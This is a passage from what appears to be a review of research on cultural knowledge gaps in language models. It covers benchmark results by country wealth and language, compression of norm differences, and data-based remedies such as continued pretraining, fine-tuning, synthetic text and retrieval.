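Every model did worse on local facts than on widely documented ones. For the four commercial models, the average drop was 14.5 points in the original language. Random guessing among four options shrinks the measured gap by a quarter, so this drop corresponds to a gap of about 19 points in knowledge. This is some of the most direct evidence that documentation affects what models know, because it compares facts rather than whole countries.

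The comparison may be circular because GPT-5.5 assigned the categories, partly by judging whether major English sources cover a fact. If it tended to label a fact as local when it didn't recognise it, the local category would contain more facts that models don't know, regardless of how much text exists about them. In a sample, its labels matched human annotators' labels 76% of the time, which limits the problem but doesn't rule it out.

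Zhang and colleagues found that models did better in English on neutral questions translated from English. INCLUDE-2.0 instead used neutral questions from local sources, which GPT-5.5 translated into English. On these, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude did slightly better in the original language. The models and questions differ between the two studies, but the reversal suggests that translation itself lowers accuracy somewhat. Tests translated from English may therefore exaggerate how badly models understand other languages, while tests translated into English may hide this weakness.

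Small open models still did better in English, even on local facts. Llama 3.1-8B scored 29.5% in the original languages, hardly above guessing, and 35.4% in English. Romanou and colleagues also found that the questions models missed in both the original language and English were concentrated in particular countries.

### Recall of events and national wealth

In *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) checked whether models know more about richer countries by testing their recall of news events, a different kind of knowledge from customs. They took events from Wikipedia's yearly summaries for 22 countries and used DeepSeek-V3 to write questions from the linked news reports. Nine models, including GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick, answered the questions. Scores for 12 countries were at least 20 points below those for the United States, and the largest gap was 41 points.

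The table gives rank correlations between each country's average score and four national statistics. It covers only events before 2023, which could have appeared in every model's training data.

| Statistic | Questions in English | Questions in the country's language |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Human Development Index | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Average years of schooling | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Population | 0.15 | 0.02 |

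In English, a country's total GDP predicted the scores better than its Human Development Index (HDI) did. GDP accounted for about 53% of the variation in the ranking, and HDI for about 30%. CultureAtlas's choice of example countries also fits GDP better. Population alone predicted almost nothing, so it isn't enough for a country to have many people who could write about it.

The HDI correlates much more strongly with scores when the questions are in local languages, and a few countries may be responsible. For 10 of the 16 countries with translated questions, using the local language changed the average score by less than 3 points. But scores dropped sharply for Ethiopia in Amharic and for Papua New Guinea in Tok Pisin, and both countries have a low HDI. With only 22 countries, two large drops can raise the correlation considerably.

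Wikipedia's coverage also affects the test. Almeida and colleagues found 3,843 events for the United States and 65 for Papua New Guinea, which left only 59 English questions about that country. The test also counted refusals as wrong answers. Qwen2-72B lost the most accuracy outside English, largely because it refused more often, so part of its gap reflects caution rather than missing knowledge.

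## How models represent the norms and values of less documented societies

Whether it is acceptable to argue at a party has no single right answer for a whole society. Researchers therefore survey many people in each society and compare a model's estimate with their average answer. A model can misrepresent a society in three ways:

- Larger error: the estimates for that society are further from what people there say than the estimates for other societies are.
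- Flattened differences: the estimates make societies look more alike than they are.
- A default to a dominant society: the answers fit one society, often the United States, whoever is asking.

Erasing differences between countries and favouring some countries over others are harms that can occur separately. A model that gave everyone the world's average answer would erase all differences without favouring any country. One that gave everyone American answers would also erase the differences, but its errors would probably be small for Canada and large for Iraq.

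### Error, correlation and compression

Suppose a survey asks people in four societies to rate one behaviour from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Two models then estimate each society's average rating. The numbers are invented.

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Society D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
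| Model 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Model 1 ranks the societies correctly but makes them too similar. Researchers measure this compression as a ratio of standard deviations:

compression ratio = standard deviation of the model's estimates ÷ standard deviation of the survey averages

Model 1 has a ratio of 0.45 ÷ 1.12, or 0.40, so it estimates the differences at 40% of their measured size. Its correlation with the survey is 1. Model 2 has a ratio of 1 because its estimates vary as much as the survey's, but its correlation is 0 because it assigns the differences to the wrong societies.

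The average error is 0.6 points for Model 1 and 1.5 for Model 2. A program that answered 0 for every society would have an average error of 1.0, so guessing the differences between societies wrongly can produce a larger error than ignoring them. Researchers usually calculate the error for each society separately, across many behaviours, to see which societies a model gets most wrong.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

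Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used all three measures on four models. Their benchmark was a 2023–2024 survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Its 150 scenarios combined 15 behaviours, such as kissing, arguing and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations. For every scenario and society, the researchers asked each model five times, in English, to estimate the average rating that people in that society would give.

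| Model | Compression ratio | Correlation across societies | Average error within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

All four models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Eriksson and colleagues first found this underestimation in GPT-5, then registered it as a prediction before testing the other three models. Sampling noise in the survey explains little of the underestimation. After correction for noise, the ratios of estimated to measured differences were 0.47 to 0.54, and the correlations were 0.26 to 0.40.

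The models were poor at estimating which societies mind a given behaviour most. They were much better at estimating which behaviours people within one society find more acceptable, and those estimates correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87.

How poorly the models did depended on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models did best on behaviours that respondents tended to call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences of this kind. This would fit the idea that models learn what people write down, but 15 behaviours are too few to confirm it.

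Within a society, the models spread their ratings 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as respondents did, so a general habit of giving cautious numbers doesn't explain the compression. The cause could be missing knowledge, or prompts that fail to bring out what a model has learned, and the study's results are consistent with either.

Some compression of the differences between societies is reasonable when a model has little information about them. If estimates correlate with the truth at 0.27, their squared error is lowest when they vary 27% as much as the truth does. GPT-5's estimates varied 49% as much, so they overstated the differences relative to what that correlation justifies. The comparison is rough because both figures are averages over many scenarios, but it suggests that the weak correlations are the more basic problem. Making the estimates more varied would make them less accurate unless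 the model also learned which societies differ. Compressed answers are still misleading for someone moving abroad, because they make the new country sound more like home than it is.

The survey is an imperfect benchmark. On average, 70% of a society's respondents were students, and the number of ratings per scenario and society ranged from 1 to 217, with a median of 54. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students specifically and compared its answers with students' ratings, the correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. The survey's averages for some broader values, such as belief in God, correlated with nationally representative data at 0.73 to 0.85. The samples are therefore probably good enough to show that the models did badly, but not to measure exactly how badly.

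The models were also weak on change over time. For 26 societies, Eriksson and colleagues compared their survey with one from about twenty years earlier and asked the models to estimate both periods. Three of the models got the direction of change right in only 46% to 52% of scenarios, and Gemini in 65%. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) reports that models are similarly weak on changes in national values but better on differences between countries. Models may be more accurate on broad values, which researchers have measured and written about for decades, than on everyday norms such as whether Peruvians mind someone singing on a bus.

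### From websites to development

An earlier study, *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024), linked accuracy directly to the amount of text online. The researchers asked GPT-4o to answer 94 questions from the World Values Survey as a citizen of a given country would. They tested 21 country-language pairs, asking each question in the paired language. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the survey average by at least 50% of that average.

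The error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the fewest resources as for those with the most. The logarithm of a language's share of websites accounted for 44% of the variance in error rates, compared with 72% for the older GPT-4-turbo.

The 44% figure is a correlation across 21 data points, and Kazemi and colleagues did not control for national wealth or for cultural similarity to wealthy countries. They also left out Mandarin, for which GPT-4o had an unusually high error rate despite plenty of text. Including it would probably have weakened the relationship. The error rule is also uneven, because on a ten-point scale an answer counts as an error if it is 1 point off a survey average of 2, but has to be 4 points off an average of 8.

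GPT-4o made fewer errors than GPT-4-turbo in low-resource languages, but more in some high-resource ones, especially American English. Both changes would weaken the link between errors and web text, so the drop from 72% to 44% doesn't simply mean that the model improved in low-resource languages.

Eriksson and colleagues studied far more societies. They used the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines health, schooling and income, for the 85 societies that have an HDI score. They removed each model's overall tendency to rate a society's behaviours too strictly or too leniently. In all four models, the remaining error was lower for societies with higher HDI, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.77.

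They then adjusted for how atypical a society's norms are, measured by their distance from the average of the other societies, and for how widely its average survey ratings vary across the 150 scenarios. The table shows the relationship between HDI and error before and after this adjustment, on the same standardised scale.

| Model | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.75 | −0.14 |
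| GPT-5.4 | −0.52 | +0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.66 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.77 | −0.17 |

About four fifths of the relationship disappeared for GPT-5 and Gemini. For the other two models, what remained could be due to chance.

### What the adjustment shows

The spread of a society's ratings affects a model's error even when the model ranks behaviours correctly. Suppose a model estimates +2 for one behaviour and −2 for another. If the society's averages are +1.5 and −1.5, each estimate is off by 0.5 points. If they are +0.8 and −0.8, each is off by 1.2. The models generally spread their estimates too widely within societies, so they made larger errors for societies whose ratings were close together. Less developed societies tended to have such ratings.

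A correlation of −0.7 between HDI and error is not good evidence that missing text causes the errors, because HDI does little to predict a model's accuracy among societies with equally typical norms and equally spread ratings.

Models still make larger errors for people in less developed societies, whatever the statistical reason, so the adjustment doesn't show that models know all societies equally well. Adjusting for atypical norms may also remove part of the effect of missing text. If a model has learned little about a society, it may predict what is typical elsewhere, which produces large errors only where norms are unusual. "Typical" also leans Western here, because 38 of the 90 societies belong to a group of mostly European countries that also includes the United States and Australia. And HDI and the spread of ratings correlate at 0.71, so the analysis can't cleanly separate their effects.

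Eriksson and colleagues also report the correlation between models' estimates and survey ratings within each society, which doesn't depend on how widely either is spread. It averaged 0.86 to 0.91 in Western societies, depending on the model, and 0.76 to 0.79 in African ones. By this measure, there is still a regional gap that the mechanical effect doesn't explain, although survey noise lowers the correlation more where ratings are close together.

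The models also captured only part of how societies differ from the world average. If people in a society rate a behaviour 1 point below that average and a model estimates 0.25 points below, the model has recovered a quarter of the difference. The models recovered 18% to 29% of these differences for Western societies, 18% to 33% for African ones and 26% to 44% for Asian ones, so they did not clearly capture more of what sets Western societies apart. Their errors seem to be smaller for Western societies partly because a generic answer is closer to those societies' actual ratings.

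### Life satisfaction, values and climate opinion

Other studies find larger errors for poorer or less connected countries, though the size of the effect varies widely. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) gave four models the survey profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries, including their income, health and country. The models had to predict each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. They were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression, which had the advantage of learning from other respondents in the same survey.

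More strikingly, the models understated how much life satisfaction differs between countries. After accounting for personal circumstances such as income and health, countries' life satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. In the models' predictions, most countries fell within about 0.5 points of the United States, even though each profile named the country. The models missed the high satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru and most of the low satisfaction in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe.

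The models also predicted that extra income would raise life satisfaction by almost the same amount everywhere, whereas in the survey it raised satisfaction more in less developed countries. For three of the four models, the error that personal circumstances could not explain was larger in countries with a lower Human Development Index (HDI). For Claude 3.5 Haiku, that error was largely unrelated to HDI.

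*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared whole distributions of answers instead of averages. An average can hide the fact that half of a society strongly agrees and half strongly disagrees. The study tested nine open models on 160 questions from the World Values Survey in 59 countries, and scored from 0 to 1 how closely each model's distribution matched the real one. Most models were more accurate for countries with higher GDP per person, more internet use and better governance.

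The differences between countries were systematic but fairly small. GLM-4-9B, a Chinese model, had the best average score (0.739) and a standard deviation across countries of about 0.036, so a country one standard deviation below the average would score about 0.70. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest of the nine models, varied the most across countries relative to its average score, even though larger models may know more rare facts.

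*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) tested how well models estimate what people believe about each other. Across 125 countries, people greatly underestimate how many of their compatriots would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates of the gap between perceived and actual willingness correlated with the survey at 0.77, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's at 0.15. National wealth explained 11% to 27% of the variance in the models' errors, and internet use 8% to 24%.

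The correlation of 0.77 is weak evidence of cultural knowledge, because the prompt supplied national statistics, including the share of people who said they would give. Both the real and estimated gaps appear to be calculated from that share, which alone would raise the correlation. When Powdthavee and Geiger attached the wrong country names to the statistics, the errors hardly changed. Given only a country's name, Claude was off by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 5.4 when the prompt added people's own willingness to give.

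A model can exaggerate differences in food between countries while understating differences in norms. MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026) describes a test of eight open models on nine topics in 170 countries. People expected national dishes to differ between countries, but all eight models treated food like currency, as if neighbouring cuisines had almost nothing in common. The researchers suggest that the models had learned national dishes as separate stereotypes and missed the ingredients and cooking styles that neighbouring countries share.

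### False claims about poorer countries

Models tend to make larger errors about countries with a low HDI, and they also tend to write false articles about them more often. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) tested how often models write articles based on false claims. They turned 440 claims that fact-checkers had rejected into templates and inserted names from each of 195 countries. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the article for 65.6% of the English prompts about the United States and 83.3% of those about Eswatini.

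Across countries, the rate correlated with HDI at −0.355, so HDI accounts for about 13% of the variation. The language of the prompt could matter more. In a smaller test with claims about eight regions, Llama complied with more than 97% of the requests in Nepali for every region.

Refusals don't directly measure what a model knows. A model may refuse claims about the United States because it recognises them as false, or because its developers' safety training focused on American politics. Some claims also become more plausible when the country changes. One template asks for an article about two cases of Marburg virus, which has caused outbreaks in several African countries but would be surprising in Australia. Khan and colleagues had Llama judge whether it had complied, and it agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time. That is accurate enough to detect an 18-point difference, but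 it doesn't show what caused the difference.

### Local-language prompting

Eriksson and colleagues also tested whether prompts in local languages bring out knowledge of norms that English prompts do not. They used 30 scenarios in 16 societies, including Rwanda, for which they used Kinyarwanda prompts.

| Model | Compression ratio, English | Compression ratio, local language | Correlation, English | Correlation, local language |
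|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.235 | 0.330 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.145 | 0.268 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.242 | 0.285 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.304 | 0.427 |

Every model estimated larger differences in the local languages. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the average error fell by only 0.02 to 0.11 points. Claude's estimates became twice as varied but hardly more accurate.

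Part of the extra variation comes from the languages themselves. A model may give higher ratings in Portuguese than in Chinese whatever society it is rating, so asking about Brazil in Portuguese and China in Chinese would create a difference that comes only from the language. To check for this, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four of their languages. GPT-5.4's compression ratio was 0.39 higher than in English when they asked about each society in its own language, but on average it was no higher when they asked about all four societies in the same one of these languages.

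Comparing Algeria and Saudi Arabia is a simpler test, because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the surveyed differences between the two countries, whether prompted in English or Arabic. Prompting in Arabic doesn't specify which Arab country to describe, and naming the country didn't help enough.

The language of a prompt can greatly change a model's answer to a single question. In an example chosen to illustrate this, Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B whether Jordanians would choose freedom or security. In the survey, 90% chose security. The model gave freedom a probability of 100% when prompted in English, but gave security 79.2% when prompted in Arabic. Across 27 countries, prompts in Chinese, Arabic or Spanish usually improved accuracy, but the Llama 3 models became less accurate in Arabic. For four of the eight models,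 accuracy improved mainly for certain language groups, so it did not become more equal across countries.

### Which society a model falls back on

Eriksson and colleagues also had the models rate all 150 scenarios without naming a society in the prompt. For three of the four models, these ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States. Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States a close second.

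The researchers ranked the 90 societies by how close the models' estimates for each were to the average of the others. The United States came between 40th and 81st, so it was not simply the most average country in the estimates. The default ratings also did not match real Americans especially well. In a ranking of how close each society's survey results were to the default ratings, the United States came between 4th and 24th. An American who asks for advice may therefore get answers based on a somewhat inaccurate picture of American norms.

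Naming the country doesn't always stop a model's answers from leaning towards American ones. In the World Values Survey, about 60% of Americans and over 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely. Jian and colleagues found that GLM-4-9B's figure was around 40% for both countries. On more than half of all the questions, its answers for Iraq were closer to real Americans' answers than to real Iraqis'. This looks like a default to the United States, but it could also be flattening, where a model pulls every country towards the world average. If Iraqi answers are unusual, flattening would also move the model's Iraqi answers closer to the American ones. Comparing the model's Iraqi answers with those of several other countries would show which explanation is right.

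The culture that models default to also varies by topic. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared the metaphors models produce when the prompt names a culture with those they produce when it doesn't. For time and death, the metaphors produced without a named culture were significantly closer to the American ones than to those of some other cultures. For success and freedom, they were sometimes closer to another culture's metaphors than to the American ones.

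Most evidence that language models default to Western values comes from American models, so the default could reflect who builds them. But *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models. One possible reason is that developers in both countries train on much of the same English web text.

A model can appear to tailor medical advice to a patient when it is mostly giving its default advice. Varadarajan and colleagues gave models conversations in which simulated patients from six non-Western cultures revealed which of their culture's norms they followed and which they avoided. GPT-5.2's health advice met 51.7% of the checks for norms that patients avoided, but only 6.5% for norms that they followed. Without the conversations, it scored 47.3% and 3.5%. Its advice therefore already suited people who avoid these norms, and it adapted very little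 to people who follow them.

Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because even when the prompt stated the patient's norms, GPT-5.2 met only 22.2% of the checks for the norms that patients followed. A language model scored the responses and agreed with human annotators on 62% to 64% of a sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But scoring errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 45 points.

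## What happens when more data are added

If models know some communities badly because text is missing, adding text should improve that knowledge and removing text should reduce it. Training experiments can test this better than comparisons between countries, because researchers can change a model's data and keep most other things the same. Places with little text also differ from others in wealth, script and much else, so comparing countries can't establish that missing text is the cause.

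*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* describes an experiment that removed text. The researchers trained versions of a small English model on Persian web pages. They tested each version in Persian on 500 facts, each with one right answer and four plausible wrong ones.

| Persian training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| All of it | 46.6% |
| All except sentences that mention a fact's subject (8.5% of the text) | 32.4% |
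| All except a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% |

Deleting the relevant sentences removed about two thirds of the benefit of Persian training: (46.6 − 32.4) ÷ (46.6 − 26.0) = 0.69. Deleting unrelated sentences did no harm. Other Persian text was a poor substitute for text about these particular subjects.

English text was a poor substitute too, especially for local facts. Persian-related subjects, such as historical figures, had a median of 284 mentions in the English corpus, compared with 196,000 for internationally famous subjects. After the deletion, the model could correctly answer questions in Persian about only a quarter of the Persian-related facts it knew in English, little better than guessing. That result rests on about 24 facts, so it is only suggestive.

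Adding text is a harder test to run, because for many communities nobody has the missing text.

### Further pretraining on local text

Developers can continue pretraining a finished model on a corpus mostly in the target language. They usually mix in some English so that the model loses less of what it learned earlier.

The effect of added data on cultural knowledge is easiest to see in Japanese, because several teams have adapted models to the language. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, compared adapted models with the original models on three tests of Japanese culture and on school mathematics.

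| Model | NIILC questions | JMMLU culture questions | JAQKET quiz | Maths in Japanese | Maths in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7 | 71.6 | 27.5 | 53.2 | 78.8 |
| Swallow (Llama with more Japanese) | 58.3 | 85.7 | 65.5 | 60.0 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 26.8 | 84.3 | 49.9 | 76.0 | 87.2 |
| ABEJA (Qwen with more Japanese) | 42.5 | 90.9 | 70.5 | 32.8 | 90.8 |
| Sarashina 3B (large share of Japanese from the start) | 52.0 | 81.9 | 68.2 | 60.4 | 76.0 |

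Swallow gained between 14 and 38 points on the culture tests and lost only 2 in English maths. ABEJA also gained on culture, but its score for maths in Japanese fell by more than half. Another adapted version of Qwen, bakeneko, hardly improved on culture. Sarashina has about a tenth as many weights as Qwen2.5 32B, yet it did much better on two of the three culture tests.

Takase and Honda then compared the scores with the computing power each developer had used on Japanese text, measured as the number of weights times the number of Japanese tokens. Cultural scores rose roughly with the logarithm of this amount, so each tenfold increase raised them by about the same number of points. This relationship explained 57% of the variation between models. By this measure, further pretraining was no more efficient than training on Japanese from the start. The models came from different teams that had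 used different methods, and Takase and Honda had to estimate the share of Japanese in the training data from random text the models generated.

Japanese is in the top Joshi class, and a developer who tried to repeat this with Luganda would soon run out of text. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used much less text, training open models on 26 billion tokens. These were mainly in 20 African languages, with some English, French, Portuguese and Arabic, code, mathematics and translated text. They then trained a second version of one model on text that covered 30 more languages. Tests existed for five of the added languages: Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof.

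| Test in the added languages | Trained without their text | Trained with their text |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 24.1 | 56.3 |
| Recognising what a user wants | 32.4 | 61.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 36.8 | 51.6 |
| Maths | 8.1 | 21.1 |
| General knowledge | 32.7 | 37.7 |

The five added languages' average over seven tests rose from 32.0 to 48.6. It had been 32.3 before any training on African languages, so training on text in 20 other African languages had not helped these five. The average for the original 20 languages stayed at 58.3 after the additions.

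This is strong evidence that a model needs text in a language to handle that language. It is weaker evidence about culture, which none of the seven tests measured. General knowledge improved by only 5 points, while translation improved by 32. When Yu and colleagues gave a 12-billion-weight Gemma model only ordinary text, without code, maths or translations, its general knowledge score in African languages fell slightly, from 48.2 to 46.7.

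Languages with less text tended to gain more. In the smallest Gemma model, Yoruba rose by 17.2 points and Oromo by 16.1, but Swahili by only 1.7. The effect on English and French depended on the starting model. Llama 3.1 8B lost 7.5 points in English and 5.2 in French, while Qwen 3 8B gained slightly in English and lost 2.9 points in French.

Better language skill doesn't always bring better access to local knowledge. Zhang and colleagues studied five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. All five handled their target language better than general models did on average. After correcting for language skill, they found that asking cultural questions in the local language helped the Greek and Polish models more than average, but helped the Persian and Arabic ones slightly less than average. Regional models' results on riddles were also unimpressive.

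### Fine-tuning on cultural questions and answers

Fine-tuning needs far less text than pretraining, so researchers can choose examples for the facts they contain. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Cartography*, built a tool called CultureExplorer to find facts that a model lacks:

1. A language model proposes questions about a culture that it can answer only with low confidence.
2. A person from that culture supplies the answers and edits the questions, steering the model towards topics that matter to people there.
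3. Researchers fine-tune a model on the result.

Compared with simply having people answer the model's questions, the tool turned up more knowledge that DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o lacked even when they could search the web. After training on this material, Llama 3.1 8B scored 19.2% higher in the best case on tests of similar cultural knowledge, though a small model from 2024 had a lot of room to improve. Still, the scarcity explanation predicts such a gain when the added examples contain facts the model didn't have.

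In *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale, with models that read both images and text. They selected people, places and objects linked to 42 countries in Wikidata and downloaded pictures of them. They used templates to turn the recorded facts into questions, such as where the person in a picture was born, and language models to make the wording more natural. Image-reading models then removed questions that didn't match their picture. Their dataset, CulturalGround, has 22 million question-and-answer pairs in 39 languages. They trained an existing model, Pangea-7B, on a large part of it to create CulturalPangea.

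| Test | Pangea-7B | CulturalPangea |
|---|---|---|
| Naming what a picture shows (MERLIN) | 66.0 | 81.1 |
| Writing captions (XM100) | 29.7 | 36.9 |
| Exam questions (M3Exam) | 42.0 | 46.7 |
| Cultural understanding (ALM-Bench) | 59.9 | 63.5 |
| Cultural understanding (CVQA) | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Cultural understanding (MaRVL) | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| Questions about pictures (MaXM) | 53.3 | 53.9 |
| Average | 55.3 | 60.3 |

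MERLIN accounts for over 40% of the headline gain of 5 points. The average gain on the three tests of cultural understanding was 2.5 points.

Some low-resource languages gained much more than the average on ALM-Bench, including Sinhala (15.0 points), Irish (9.1) and Amharic (5.3). The added data in those languages may not fully explain their gains, because 17 languages with no examples in CulturalGround also gained 3.3 points on average, close to the 3.6 for the test as a whole, and Scots Gaelic gained 11.1. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that the model transferred knowledge from the languages in the dataset. Alternatively, the model may simply have got better at identifying things in pictures and at answering multiple-choice questions, since it had trained on 5 million of them. Training a second model on the same number of questions without cultural content would help to separate these explanations.

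The gains also depended on the subject. Relative to the starting scores, accuracy rose by about 11% on heritage and 9% on food, but by less than 1% on festivals. Wikidata has better information about who built a temple than about what people do there, and Nyandwi and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset contains little about social norms.

Models mostly kept their other abilities. CulturalPangea's scores on general tests dropped by 2% to 3% early in training, then recovered and ended above their starting point. Nyandwi and colleagues had mixed in 5.8 million ordinary examples to keep the model from losing what it had already learned. *MELLA* (2025), which also covers image-and-text models, reports that fine-tuning on a single low-resource language did not harm English or Chinese. However, teaching the language first and cultural knowledge afterwards often damaged the language skills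 the model had just learned.

Fine-tuning can also fail when the examples contain few local facts. This happened when Sahu and colleagues selected cultural examples from a mostly translated dataset. They suggest that creating cultural examples specifically for fine-tuning may work better.

### Translated and model-generated text

Where people have written too little, developers can have a large model write more. El Mekki, Atou and colleagues (2025), in *NileChat*, did this for Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, two dialects with many speakers and little written text. They combined three kinds of material:

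- translations of 5.5 million English educational texts
- stories, blog posts, reviews and conversations that a model wrote from local news, Wikipedia articles and proverbs, in the voices of 1,200 invented people based on answers to the World Values Survey
- about 140,000 real web articles, found by searching for local foods, clothes, festivals and other topics

After El Mekki and colleagues further pretrained their 3-billion-weight model on this material and other public text, it did better than Arabic models of similar size and about as well as larger ones, including on tests of cultural knowledge and values. Because they added everything together, we can't tell from that result which material helped. The translations probably did more for language than for culture, since English textbooks contain little about Moroccan weddings. They were also less like everyday speech. On a scale from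 0 for standard Arabic to 1 for pure dialect, the Moroccan translations averaged 0.32, compared with 0.72 for the stories and other cultural texts.

Generating the new text took 4 graphics processors 1,096 hours, compared with 750 hours for pretraining the small model on the final corpus.

Smaller sets of generated questions can raise scores too. *C-Mining* (2026) reports that 50,000 generated examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the strict true-or-false version of CulturalBench from 34.8% to 40.8%. A question counts as correct only if the model labels all four of its statements correctly, so if errors occur at random, accuracy on single statements rose from about 77% to 80%. *C-Mining* attributes the gain to activating "dormant cultural knowledge". If that is right, the model already had the facts, and the experiment is stronger evidence that it had trouble accessing them than that its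 training data contained too few.

The balance of languages in the training data can affect which communities benefit. *CulFiT* (2025) trains on generated critiques of answers, sampled evenly from over 100 countries. Scores on questions in the local language started very low but rose substantially, from 12.4 to 20.1 in Sundanese and from 8.3 to 12.3 in Amharic. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) had a model answer questions in several languages and trained it on the answers that agreed. Scores on English questions about 16 regions rose by 5.03% on average. But the model got worse at answering in Hausa, Assamese and Sundanese, which supplied less than 1% of the cultural training data, and the English average doesn't show this harm to the communities with the least data. Scores on two general tests also fell by about 1%.

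### Looking up documents when a question is asked

A retrieval system leaves the model's weights alone and supplies documents along with each question. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) describes one that searches four cultural datasets, including CultureAtlas:

1. Software turns each entry into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores it.
2. When a question arrives, a program extracts the important parts and turns them into a search query.
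3. The system retrieves the entries that best match the query.
4. As an optional step, the model checks each entry and discards those that are irrelevant.
5. The model answers the question with the remaining entries in front of it.

The contents of the datasets matter as much as the search. One of the four, SeeGULL, is a collection of stereotypes, so the system could retrieve a prejudice and present it to the model as background information.

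In Chowdhury and colleagues' test of Bengali culture, every model did substantially better when the researchers supplied context with the questions. This gives an idea of the best that retrieval could achieve, because a real system has to find the context first. *MSQA* (2026), a test of short factual questions in many languages, reports that general web search does not consistently close cultural gaps and recommends searching authoritative sources in local languages. Web search even lowered GPT-5.5's score on the riddles in CulturalRiddles.

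Retrieval is attractive for poorly documented communities because a model may need hundreds of documents to learn a custom, whereas a search needs to find only one good page. Retrieval can't help with customs that nobody has written down, so it may still help well-documented communities more. It doesn't make the model forget anything, because the weights stay the same. But the retrieved documents use up tokens, which is a particular drawback in a language like Amharic.

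### Who supplies the data

Researchers can collect cultural data from the web, from language models or from people in the community. The choice affects who checks the facts and who controls how the data are used.

| | Web pages | Language models | Local contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low per item | Low to generate, higher with human checks | High, since people need time and pay |
| Typical errors | Outdated pages and outsiders' mistakes | Plausible inventions and repeated stereotypes | One person's view taken for everyone's |
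| Consent | Collectors rarely ask the writers | Nobody asks the community | Contributors can agree to stated uses |
| Ownership | Writers may hold copyright but have little control | Usually the developer controls the dataset | Depends on the agreement |

*CULTUREINSTRUCT* (Pham, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the web can supply large amounts of training data with little human labour. Its software turned public web sources into 430,000 training examples on 11 cultural topics. Collecting as many through interviews, at ten minutes per example, would take one person about 72,000 hours.

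The SCALE repository, which Stepanyan and colleagues built at Google, used all three sources. After collecting items from Wikidata, they had Gemini 1.5 Pro suggest up to 300 more for each country and topic. Human checking was the main expense at this stage, so they sent local reviewers only the 30% of suggestions with the least search traffic, assuming that obscure items were the most likely to be wrong. Three people judged each of these, and a single "yes" was enough to keep it. This rule keeps regional customs that most people in the country don't know, but it also lets more errors through. The other 70% had no human check.

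Stepanyan and colleagues could afford to recruit and pay contributors in only 9 of their 29 countries, including Ghana, India and Indonesia, and for only three topics: food, clothing and festivals. They have used SCALE to measure which countries models mention but have not trained a model on it, so their results don't yet show whether the items that local people added improve answers more than the items collected more cheaply.

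Models are also limited as a source because they can supply only what they have learned. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) describes extracting everyday cultural knowledge about five countries from language models, which worked better in English, even for Chinese, Indonesian and Arabic cultures. Training new models on such material could pass on the same imbalance. CultureExplorer avoids much of this problem by using the model to find gaps and having people fill them.

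### Consent and ownership

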